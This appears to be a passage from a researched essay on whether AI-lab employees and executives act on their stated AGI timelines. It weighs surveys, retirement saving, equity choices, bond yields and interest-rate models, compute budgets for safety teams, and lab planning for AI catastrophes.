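An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to make safety something AI companies compete on and remained true to its vision, but didn't address what its employees believe. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, rejected the idea that Anthropic speaks for people who work on AI safety, and said that many researchers he knows consider it the company most likely to get everyone killed. His objection is compatible with Coxon's description, because Anthropic's employees could understand the danger even if the company were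 the most dangerous one.

### Executives, in private and in public

Coxon and the employees who talked to Axios disagree about how seriously executives take the risks. Coxon said many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people express fear in private. In November, several employees at frontier developers told Mills that their executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were.

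Both descriptions could be accurate. They may concern different executives, or the same executives as described by people who know them more or less well. A senior researcher may hear the chief executive admit over dinner that he is frightened, while a junior engineer who sees only the launch date reasonably concludes that he isn't. Executives may also use the newest models less than the people who train them do, since they spend much of their time with investors and officials. If so, felt belief could be weaker among executives, even though they have the most power over the models, because they would have the least experience of them. This is a guess, but a lab could easily check its own records to see how much its executives use the models.

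Coxon's claim about private fear matters because many people suspect that the labs exaggerate the power of their products to sell them. If people at the labs are more alarmed in private than in public, marketing doesn't fully explain the labs' claims. However, public statements have become so blunt that they leave less and less room for anyone to be franker in private. Anthropic's prospectus, published for investors before it listed its shares, warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lawyers put a long list of risks into a prospectus to protect the company from being sued, so that sentence is weak evidence of what anyone feels. In September the head of Anthropic's alignment work wrote on X that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe". He had no legal reason to write that, and it is hard to see how it would attract customers.

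The more than two dozen people who spoke to Mills described a debate about whether to release the newest models, and even whether to train more. Some thought the problems of control could be solved, while others wanted training to stop. Both sides of this safety debate seem to assume that the next model will be much more powerful, since an engineer who expected only a slight improvement would have little reason to argue over whether to train it. The assumptions people make in an argument are a better guide to felt belief than the positions they defend.

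But two dozen people would be only about half a percent of Anthropic's staff, even if all of them worked there, and some of Mills's sources on the debate over training were outside both companies. People who talk to a reporter about secret models also tend to be unusually worried, or unusually keen to win an internal argument. Their accounts show that the debate is happening, but not how many of their colleagues care about it.

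An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the release of models. Anthropic told Mills that its responsibility begins during training, because keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. It also said it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Neither company is reported to have said that the worried employees were unrepresentative, though either could have surveyed its staff to try to show this.

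### A survey that would measure it

No lab appears to have published a direct measurement of its employees' felt belief. Anthropic's survey covered people's expectations, and reporters have collected accounts of people's fears. How employees use their own money is at best indirect evidence. A direct measurement would have to observe the plans people make when nobody has just reminded them of AGI.

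Suppose an outside body sends 400 randomly chosen employees a questionnaire about work and family life and guarantees that their employer will never see individual answers. One page asks them to advise a cousin who is about to begin seven years of training as an accountant. Another page defines AGI and asks how likely they think it is that AGI will exist by the end of 2029. Half the employees get the AGI page first, and the other half get the advice page first. Raters who don't know which page came first then record whether each employee's advice takes AI into account.

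The order of the pages should make no difference to an employee who feels the AGI, because she will think of it either way. An employee who believes in it only abstractly will mention it only if she has just given it a high probability. If 70 percent of the people who estimate the probability first mention AI, and only 40 percent of those who estimate it afterward do, then around 30 percent of the staff expect AGI but take it into account only when reminded. With 200 people in each group, that estimate would have a margin of error of about nine points.

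Some people would mention AI after the reminder only because they guessed that the researchers wanted them to. Earthquakes would be a useful comparison, because many of these employees live near San Francisco, where most people accept that a major one is likely. The questionnaire could also ask them to advise a friend who is buying an old brick house there, with a question about earthquakes either before or after the request for advice. If the reminder makes as much difference for earthquakes as for AGI, people at the labs forget about AGI no more than they forget about other large events that haven't happened yet.

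After the employee gives her credence and her advice, she should also see them side by side, with a chance to explain or change either. If she explains that her cousin may as well train because no choice of career will matter after AGI, her advice fits her credence and there is no gap. If she rewrites the advice instead, there was a gap. She should also be asked separately how often in the past week she felt afraid of AI or excited about it, so that nobody mistakes a calm person for one who doesn't expect AGI.

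Giving the questionnaire at both companies in the same month could test Coxon's comparison without relying on his memory of OpenAI. If he is right only about danger, the two groups of staff would mention AI to the cousin equally often but differ in how afraid they were. If the difference extends beyond danger, OpenAI's employees would need the reminder more often, even when they gave the same credence as Anthropic's. Comparing executives with their staff would be much harder, because a lab has so few executives that their colleagues could probably guess who had written what.

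## Do savings, careers and market prices match the stated timelines?

Several people in AI have described what they do with their own money, and economists have tried to infer from bond prices whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. No lab has published a study of how its employees plan their lives. A choice that requires a sacrifice is often better evidence of felt belief than a forecast, but two people with the same timeline can have good reasons to make opposite choices.

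### Saving for retirement

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI, has stopped saving for retirement. "I just don't expect the world to be around," he told *The Atlantic*, according to Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*. Elon Musk, who founded the lab xAI, also calls retirement saving irrelevant, but he expects AI to create abundance, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*. A lack of retirement savings therefore doesn't show which of these futures a person expects. Neither man is strong evidence of how lab staff save, since Soares's institute doesn't sell AI models and Musk is too rich to need a pension.

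Someone less certain than Soares should usually save less than they would without AGI, but not stop. Suppose the economist from earlier has $100 to divide between this year and one year of retirement. Her savings earn nothing, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to her in a year when she spends twice as much. If she were sure of an ordinary future, she would save $50. If she thinks AGI is 70 percent likely and would make her savings worthless, the expected value to her of a saved dollar falls to 0.3 times what it was. The best amount to save, *x*, satisfies 0.3/*x* = 1/(100 − *x*), so *x* is about $23.

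In the thread *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as they can, one user reports still saving for retirement but spending more freely, throwing more parties and moving into a career in AI. Another contributor argues that a Roth account, an American retirement account, is better than an ordinary taxable one even for someone who is sure the world will end by 2030, because savers pay the same tax at the start and can withdraw their contributions at any time. So an employee could pay into a retirement account every month without expecting to retire.

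A post on the same forum is titled *No one in my org puts money in their pension*. A commenter gave further reasons to use retirement accounts, such as the protection some of them offer against creditors after a lawsuit. These reasons have nothing to do with AI, and they could easily decide whether someone uses such an account.

Short timelines can even be a reason to save more. In *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, one contributor argues that shares in AI companies could return a thousandfold if AGI comes soon. A commenter on *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* doubts that most readers have time to save enough to live on before their work loses its value, but still recommends an emergency fund. A contributor to *Rational retirement plans* says a sense of normality is probably his main reason to save. He has thought about AGI and chosen to live partly as though it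 weren't coming, which an observer could easily mistake for a gap between his abstract and felt beliefs.

### Children and careers

The decision to have a child depends more on whether someone expects AGI to go well than on when they expect it. Altman, who became a father in early 2025, has said that his children will never be smarter than AI, and he can consistently believe that while looking forward to their lives. Someone who fears a catastrophe might decide against children, or might think that even a few good years are worth having. A university fund would be a better clue to someone's timeline, because a parent who pays into one for a newborn assumes that degrees will still matter in eighteen years. But she may also be saving because her husband doesn't share her timeline, or to keep the option open.

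Dropping out of university is a bigger step. Forbes reported in August 2025 that a few students had left Harvard and MIT because of AI, including one who worried that AGI might kill her before she graduated. She acted on her belief, but it was again a belief about danger. A student who expected AGI to be harmless might leave just as quickly to earn money while people still paid for her skills.

A lab researcher who expects AGI in 2028 might start a project that will take until 2033. She may have forgotten her own forecast. Or she may expect AGI to finish the project in a week, in which case her early work is useful only if it makes the result better or gets the right people involved. She may also be hedging in case AGI arrives later than she expects, as the economist could reasonably do with her ten-year study. People rarely announce the projects they have turned down, so public examples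 are scarce and we can't say how often lab staff choose work that their own timelines make pointless.

### Shares and promises

Lab employees often hold much of their wealth in company shares, so giving them up can be expensive. AInauten's *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reports that Jacob Coxon told Axios he left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested. He pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing. His departure is weaker evidence about his timeline, because someone who thought the danger was ten years away might also refuse to contribute to it.

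Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he would burn his equity for a 1 percent better chance of survival. Nobody can accept the offer, so he risked nothing by making it. It is also weak evidence of when he expects AGI, because a colleague who thought AGI was decades away could sincerely make the same offer. When US agencies weigh the cost of safety rules, they value preventing one death at roughly $10 million or more, which makes a one-point better chance of survival for one person worth roughly $100,000 or more. For everyone alive, the same improvement would be worth far more than any employee's shares. The statement does show that Thomas considers the danger real enough to discuss in terms of his own money.

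Anthropic's seven cofounders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and Fortune reported in October 2026 that they can do this without losing their joint voting control. Someone who gives away 80 percent of a billion dollars still has $200 million, so the pledge needn't change how a founder lives. The timing of the gifts would be better evidence of their timelines. A founder who feels that AGI is two years away and thinks donations could make it safer has a strong reason to give now, whereas one who spreads gifts over thirty years is assuming that charities will still need money in the 2050s.

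Employees' decisions to keep or sell shares are just as hard to interpret. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of their shares, according to press reports, although the company had authorised sales of more than $10 billion. Those who kept their shares may have expected AGI to make them far more valuable, or may just have expected the company to do well for a few years as an ordinary software business. Those who sold may have doubted that AGI was coming, or believed it was and wanted to enjoy the money before AGI arrived. Selling some shares is also standard financial advice for an employee with most of her wealth in one company.

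### Why AGI should raise interest rates

Soares and Musk have opposite reasons for not saving, but if enough people agreed with either of them, savings would become scarce and interest rates would rise. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023; since retitled *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*) argues that interest rates can therefore help forecast AI. It defines transformative AI as AI that either raises world economic growth above 30 percent a year or causes human extinction. Share prices are harder to use, because the prospect of extinction lowers them while the prospect of fast growth can raise or lower them.

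The argument uses a standard formula, the Ramsey rule, with the risk of extinction added:

r = ρ + γg + δ

Here *r* is the real interest rate, which is what a lender earns after inflation. The Greek letter ρ stands for impatience, the extra return people want just for waiting a year. The expected yearly growth in consumption per person is *g*, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. The remaining letter, γ, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. When γ is 1, someone who becomes 1 percent richer values an extra dollar about 1 percent less. (Chow and his coauthors include δ in ρ and write γ as 1/σ.)

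If ρ is 1 percent, γ is 1 and extinction is impossible, growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 1 + 2, or 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. A lender who will be 30 percent richer next year will value a dollar then at about 77 cents today, so she won't lend a dollar now unless she gets back about $1.30, plus a little for waiting. A risk of extinction also raises the rate. If growth is 2 percent but there is a 10 percent chance each year that nobody will be alive to spend the money, the rate is about 13 percent.

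In the survey of Anthropic's staff, the typical employee's answers implied growth of 17.1 percent in 2030. Investors who expected the same growth should want a real return of about 18 percent for lending in that year.

Expecting AGI to speed up growth should raise interest rates, but investors are never certain it will come, and their uncertainty reduces the effect. Suppose growth is 2 percent unless AGI arrives in three years and raises it to 30 percent from then on. If investors give AGI a 70 percent chance, a ten-year bond should yield about 12 percent a year. If they give it a 10 percent chance, the bond should yield about 3.9 percent, less than a point above the 3 percent it would yield with no chance of AGI. The difference is small because, if AGI comes, people will be nearly seven times as rich as today when the bond pays out, and the payment will hardly matter to them. Investors therefore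 price the bond mostly for the future without AGI. Low interest rates are good evidence that investors don't confidently expect AGI soon, but poor evidence that they rule out a small chance of it.

Chow and his coauthors also checked whether faster expected growth goes with higher real interest rates in practice. They used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, from countries including the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries. Higher real rates went with faster growth over the following ten to twenty years. None of those countries came close to 30 percent growth, so the data can't show that the relationship would hold at growth that fast.

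### Rates at the end of 2026

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first posted their argument online, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argued that it was a long way off, and cited a 30-year real rate of 1.6 percent that May.

Rates have risen a good deal since. The 30-year real yield was about 2.95 percent on September 24, 2026, and *The Scott Bessent Trade* (Kotok, 2026) calls 3 percent a level not seen for 25 years. The 10-year real yield was 2.91 percent on December 2 (*U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, EconoTimes, 2026) and 2.95 percent four days later (*10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, Lange, 2026). All three yields are close to the 3 percent that the formula gives for ordinary growth.

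AI may explain part of the rise. *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) reports that a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank thinks investors may be expecting a productivity boom. *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026) reports that strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth. If that share applied to the whole rise in the 30-year real rate since May 2023, AI would account for about 0.27 percentage points of it. With γ at 1, investors would have raised their forecast of annual growth by about a quarter of a percentage point.

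Some of AI's effect on interest rates also has nothing to do with anyone's timeline. AI companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, which raises rates as any surge in borrowing would. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reported that in August real borrowing costs had reached their highest level in more than a decade, as AI companies and governments sold more bonds.

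Basil Halperin, who co-wrote the argument, said in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, that bond prices still didn't reflect the beliefs of people in San Francisco. He thinks interest rates would certainly reflect an expectation of growth above 10 percent. Growth of 5 percent would be astounding, he said, but an expectation of it would be hard to detect in long-term rates, because they had already risen about 3.5 percentage points since the pandemic, probably for other reasons. Low rates are therefore evidence against explosive growth, which is a narrower claim than AGI. An engineer could expect AGI in 2028 and growth of only 4 percent without disagreeing with the bond market.

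### How rates could stay low anyway

The formula assumes that growth makes an extra dollar less valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth isn't really one thing. Chow and his coauthors accept a related exception from the economist Philip Trammell. If AI keeps inventing things people badly want, such as a treatment that adds twenty healthy years of life, a rich person may still be desperate for more money and keep saving. They also accept that rates might not rise if people cared only about being richer than their neighbours, since AI that enriched everyone equally would leave them no more satisfied. Neither exception would stop the fear of extinction from raising rates.

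Uncertainty about growth can lower rates as well. People save more when they might become poorer, so the full formula subtracts ½γ²*v*, where *v* is the variance of growth. If γ is 3 and expected growth is 5 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the formula gives 1 + 15 − 18, or −2 percent. Investors could therefore accept a negative real return even while thinking constantly about AI.

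Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI automates most human work and growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Most of the gains go to people who own risky assets such as shares. Workers who fear for their wages still want safe bonds, and their demand keeps the rate down. A year earlier, Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) reached the opposite result. In that model, each household's share of the AI workforce depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, and the competition for wealth beforehand pushes rates up substantially. Changing the assumptions about ownership can reverse the predicted effect on rates, which is a good reason not to rely on the Ramsey rule to infer expectations of AGI from interest rates.

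### Bond yields around model releases

*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how interest rates move when AI news arrives, rather than what level they should be at. It tracks the yields on US government bonds around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. On the simple argument, yields should rise if a new model makes investors expect AGI sooner. Instead, they fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points between three weeks before a release and three weeks after it. The moves in these periods were no larger than usual, but they were more consistently downward.

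A revised version, Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), extends the study to 30 release dates up to December 2025. To test whether the fall in yields could be chance, they measured the changes around 5,000 sets of random dates. After correcting for having tested many bonds, they found about a 4 percent chance that random dates would produce a result this strong over the six-week window, and about a 13 percent chance over a window twice as long. They then split the releases by whether the typical AGI forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had moved earlier or later. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected AGI sooner.

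If the standard model is right, each release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad, by about 0.1 points. Thirty releases would then have lowered expected growth by about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe when investors were buying AI shares throughout. Andrews and Farboodi suggest other explanations, including Maresca's. Another is that AI enriches wealthy people, who save most of their gains and so bid up bond prices. Faster growth could also make the US government more likely to repay its debts, but the price of insurance against an American default didn't change in a way that supports this.

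In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) expanded the sample to 47 releases by adding more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the closed releases and rose by about as much around the open ones, and the changes roughly cancelled out. They did not differ meaningfully by whether AGI forecasts had moved earlier or later. Open and closed models use similar technology, so this pattern is harder to explain by timelines, and investors may have been reacting to who would profit from the technology. With so few releases, some other difference between the dates could also be responsible. The studies give some reason to think that bond investors pay attention to AI, but they don't show when investors expect AGI.

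### Betting against the bond market

Even a perfect reading of bond prices would be evidence only about investors, who may have their own gap between felt and abstract belief. A fund manager could put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50 percent and still price bonds from the last twenty years of data. A few traders who felt that AGI was close could in principle correct her mistake and profit from it, but they might wait years to be proved right, and those who expected extinction could never collect. Lab staff can't do much to move the price either, because they are few and often can't freely sell their shares.

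But an employee who thinks the market is wrong could borrow. Suppose she borrows $100,000 for ten years at a real rate of 3 percent and will owe about $134,000 in today's money. As in the bond example, she assumes a 70 percent chance of AGI in three years, and she expects her spending to rise with everyone else's. If AGI comes, she will be nearly seven times as rich, and the repayment will hurt about as much as losing $20,000 would now. If it doesn't, the repayment will hurt about as much as losing $110,000 would now. Weighted by her probabilities, the average is about $47,000, which is less than the $100,000 she receives, so by her own figures she should take the loan.

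She has decent reasons to refuse the loan. She might lose her job to AGI and still owe the debt, and a bank is unlikely to lend that much at a low rate to someone who is counting on being rich later. If her pay comes largely in lab shares, she already has a large bet on AI and may not want another. If she has considered these points and decided against the loan, she is acting on her timeline. But an employee who has never wondered whether her timeline should affect her mortgage may well have a gap between felt and abstract belief, even if she would have ended up with the same mortgage.

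## How does felt belief change the labs' plans and pace of work?

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. When it announced the team, the company warned that such AI could disempower humanity or even cause its extinction, and admitted that it did not know how to prevent this. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over the next four years. It disbanded the team less than a year later.

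How a company divides its computing power is better evidence of its priorities than a pension is of when an employee expects AGI, because chips are scarce and every team wants them. If OpenAI's leaders took superintelligence for granted when they planned, the team's computing budget should have been one of the first things affected.

### A fifth of the chips

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people who knew the Superalignment team's work, and all of them said the team never got close to 20 percent. OpenAI's leaders set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. The team asked repeatedly, and executives routinely refused. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, according to the summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.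 That figure is secondhand, but it fits what Kahn's sources told him.

The promise was also vague. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained to the team how to calculate the 20 percent, though people who are serious about a budget usually write that down. The figure could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. On the last reading, the team was on schedule when OpenAI disbanded it. The promise would also have become easier to keep as OpenAI grew, because it was for a share of the computing power the company had in 2023. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, even the most generous reading would have given the team 10 percent of it after one year and 2.5 percent after three.

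Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He wrote that he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, "until we reached a breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI was long overdue in getting serious about what AGI would mean. He ended by telling his colleagues to learn to feel the AGI, so he seems to have thought that a lack of felt belief was part of the problem.

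Five of Kahn's sources confirmed the chip shortage and said it got worse after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman came back, and nobody else on the team had enough influence to get it chips. Another source said the shortage had begun before the dismissal. If so, the team lacked chips even when Sutskever, who led the "Feel the AGI" chants, was there to argue for it.

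OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had already answered Leike on X. They thanked him and agreed that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. They also said they would rely much more on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones. By that account, they agreed with Leike that safety mattered but disagreed about how to achieve it. But Leike's team was running experiments too, and in December 2023 it had published a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one.

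OpenAI's leaders could have refused these requests whether or not they believed AGI was coming. An executive might have refused because she felt sure AGI was two years away and wanted every chip for building it, or because ChatGPT's customers were waiting and she never thought about AGI at all. In either case, OpenAI didn't allocate the chips according to what it had said about superintelligence.

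Some of the people who wanted AGI to count for more in OpenAI's plans gave up and left. Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety there remained by August 2024. He couldn't speak for everyone who had left, but he suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was proud of its safety record. If Kokotajlo was right, felt belief led some people who might have changed the company's plans to leave.

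### An intern by September

Two years later, the expectation of much more capable AI was shaping OpenAI's research plans, though not in the way Leike had hoped. On a livestream in autumn 2025, Pachocki predicted that OpenAI would have AI working at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and AI capable of more advanced research by March 2028. A reporter at The Information was struck by how specific he was. By March 2026, the company had made building an automated researcher the focus of its research, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026).

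In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal, an AI research intern (*Research acceleration*, 2026). OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The AI researcher planned for 2028 would also choose its own research questions (Fortune, 2026).

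Unlike Sutskever's chant, this plan has a date, so OpenAI can publicly miss it, and its staff have to decide what to work on in the meantime. The plan also suggests that the people behind it expect the more important change to come later. OpenAI told reporters in early September that its newest model represented AGI, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, but the company's most ambitious research goal was still 18 months away.

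Researchers' habits have changed as well. At the start of 2026, the typical OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the typical researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth a day. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during the year, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers with a broken experiment now ask an agent first, apparently without much thought.

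But she doesn't have to feel the AGI to do that, because the agents work. Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI, who has no connection with OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that the excitement about AI for longer scientific projects came largely from the success of coding agents. OpenAI's figures are also consistent with a more cautious view. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote, and a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since January 2025, but they also had much more computing power.

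Success so far doesn't fully explain the 2028 goal, which depends on progress continuing. Pachocki presented it as a prediction, but companies also hurry their staff or impress investors by setting goals they half expect to miss. A decision that makes sense only if the automated researcher arrives on time would be better evidence of belief. For example, OpenAI might stop hiring graduates who need three years of training before they can lead a project.

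### Dropping Sora

In a question-and-answer session on X in September, Coxon said that OpenAI had been forced to drop its video generator, Sora, and other side projects because Anthropic was pushing so hard towards recursive self-improvement, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026). Coxon had worked at both companies, but as a researcher, so he may have been repeating what people around him believed about an executive decision.

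His explanation is competition, which is probably a large part of the truth. But competition alone doesn't explain what a company chooses to compete on. Anthropic's work on recursive self-improvement threatened OpenAI only if OpenAI's leaders thought it might succeed. If they had thought it was a fantasy, they could have kept making videos and let Anthropic waste its money.

OpenAI's leaders may also have followed Anthropic for the sake of next year's revenue, without any view about AGI, because research into AI that writes and tests code improves the coding tools both companies sell. We would learn more from knowing what they gave up. Companies routinely cut products that lose money, but cutting a profitable one to fund research that pays off only if AI can soon improve itself would be hard to explain without felt belief.

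A lab's plans may also lead its employees to believe AGI is coming. Kokotajlo told Goldman that what people at an AI company consider reasonable depends on what the majority thinks and on the incentives they face. For example, an engineer whose managers had just cancelled her video project and moved her to work on the automated researcher would have a personal reason to believe it is coming, since otherwise they cancelled her work for nothing. A year later she may sincerely feel the AGI, and an interviewer who asked about her expectations and her job would easily assume that the belief came before the move.

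### A threshold crossed in advance

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development. The company counts the threshold as met if it either observes or expects the speed-up. On November 10, 2026, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones.

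Carlsmith wanted people to react now to changes they could see coming, and a company rule that uses the word "expects" requires this. An executive must follow the rule even if the forecast feels unreal to her, provided she admits that it is her forecast. OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team included no such rule, so the team depended on Sutskever's influence.

People at Anthropic had been talking this way since at least September, when one of them wrote in a reply to Coxon that the risk from present models was low but that recursive self-improvement was happening faster than the company had thought (Queally, 2026). That same month, Amodei, the chief executive, said he expected the capabilities of Anthropic's systems to be "quite scary" within six months to a year (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*). That is much sooner than OpenAI's 2028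 goal, although he was talking about a further step in capability, not a finished automated researcher.

The announcement also has more ordinary explanations. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had until October 2025, probably mainly because AI was helping with the research. The estimate was based partly on Anthropic's own data, so its managers could hardly ignore it. The company was also nine days from selling shares to the public, and investors can sue a company that conceals a risk it knows about. Relying on expectation may also have been convenient, because it let the managers acknowledge the speed-up without saying that models already on sale had caused it.

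Meeting a threshold also doesn't mean knowing what to do next. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon and said the company did not yet have a plan for superintelligence. The economist's unchanged study suggested that she had forgotten about AGI, but thinking about AGI is Hubinger's job, and he has no plan because nobody has solved the problem.

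### "Crunchtime"

Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that many people in the industry now describe the approach to self-improving AI as "crunchtime" or the "endgame". Software developers use "crunch" for the weeks of long hours before a launch, so the word suggests that self-improving AI is close. Since people use such words without being asked for a forecast, their slang may be better evidence of what they take for granted than a survey would be. But slang also spreads by imitation, and a new employee can pick up "endgame" before she has formed any expectation of her own.

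Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can’t Fire*, had language models mark whether speakers called AI "it" or "they" in 3,707 short passages from interviews with six well-known people in AI, without telling the models who was speaking. The four researchers among the six said "they" about 40 percent of the time before the summer of 2026 and about 70 percent of the time in September. Altman and Amodei said "it" in 95 percent of cases that year. Herbst warns that the setting may explain the researchers' change, because an advocacy group conducted many of the September interviews and asked directly about extinction.

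Pronouns don't show when anyone expects AGI, either. A count of words like "endgame" in ordinary office messages would be more relevant, particularly if it started with messages from before 2026. Anthropic could do this easily, since its employees discuss what their models can do in a Slack channel.

If "crunchtime" means longer hours, Coxon didn't say how many. OpenAI's estimate of 3.1 days of machine work for each day of human work doesn't show how long its researchers work, because it assumes a standard eight-hour day. If they worked twelve hours, the machines would be doing about two hours of work for each of theirs. Long hours would be weak evidence of felt belief anyway, because people at start-ups also work weekends to compete on products like food-delivery apps.

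Coxon also called it "kind of insane" that this work still happens on the laptops of engineers living in San Francisco, when the Manhattan Project had a bunker in the desert. He has a point, because people who had fully absorbed what they say about superintelligence might not want to build it in an ordinary office. But the Manhattan Project was a wartime government programme, and a company that moved its engineers to the desert would probably lose many of them to a competitor that hadn't. Coxon puts much of the blame on competition, and told Axios that people under pressure to race have to cut corners.

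### Preparing for the day after

Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported in October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were also privately planning for how the public and politicians would turn on them after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut people off from their banks, the internet, or even power and water. Many insiders told her they expected a major event within six to twelve months, which means by October 2027 at the latest.

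Curi thinks the labs' disaster planning is unusual because many top researchers and executives believe a major incident is inevitable. Large organisations often plan for disasters they don't expect. A hospital in San Francisco can hold an earthquake drill every spring without anyone on the staff believing the earthquake will come that year. OpenAI's spokesperson told Curi that the company's teams discuss a range of scenarios and treat none of them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

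The planners have gone into detail. They assume that Democrats will try to shut AI down quickly, but that Congress will struggle to understand the subject and to separate the economy from data-centre construction. They also assume that lawmakers won't be able to recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Carlsmith thought his gut sense lacked this kind of concrete picture.

The executives are responding mainly by educating members of Congress. They think no regulation can pass now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians turn to after a catastrophe. Any industry that expected regulation would lobby in advance, and lobbying is cheap compared with training a model. If the executives were spending heavily to help banks and water companies withstand an attack, that would be stronger evidence that they felt one coming.

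An executive could expect an AI disaster without expecting AGI. Curi describes a hacker who allegedly used existing AI tools to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. Even an executive who thought AI would never improve could look at that case and expect something worse within a year.

### The price of a short horizon

Expecting AGI soon can also make people plan badly. A campaigner for pausing AI development has complained that people give up promising projects because the benefits might not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for a project with quicker benefits and end up with a worse one. The campaigner thinks they treat their median estimate of when AGI will arrive as a deadline after which nothing counts.

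Suppose a lab employee thinks AGI has a 30 percent chance of arriving each year until it does, which puts her median just under two years away. She can choose a slow project, such as developing a new way to check whether models are honest, or a quick one. The slow project is worth nothing in the first year, 3 in the second, and 6 in each of the third and fourth. The quick one is worth 2 in each of the four years. In this example, a year's work counts only if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of that year.

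If she treats two years as a deadline, the slow project is worth 3 and the quick one 4, so she chooses the quick one. But there is a 34 percent chance that AGI will take more than three years and a 24 percent chance of more than four. When she weights each year by the chance that it will count, the slow project is worth about 5.0 and the quick one about 3.5. She should choose the slow project, even though AGI is slightly more likely than not to arrive before the project has achieved anything.

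Felt belief could make this mistake more likely. A credence can be spread over many years, but people who vividly imagine AGI usually imagine it arriving on a particular date, and someone who keeps imagining 2028 may stop thinking about 2031. The campaigner also argues that anyone who changes strategy whenever a new model comes out should have allowed for better models in the first place. Carlsmith makes the same complaint about people's fears. One person who disagreed with the campaigner accepted that people plan too much around a single year, but thought better forecasts were still worth having. A specific date can also prompt people to act if they had vaguely assumed that AGI was inevitable and nothing could be done.

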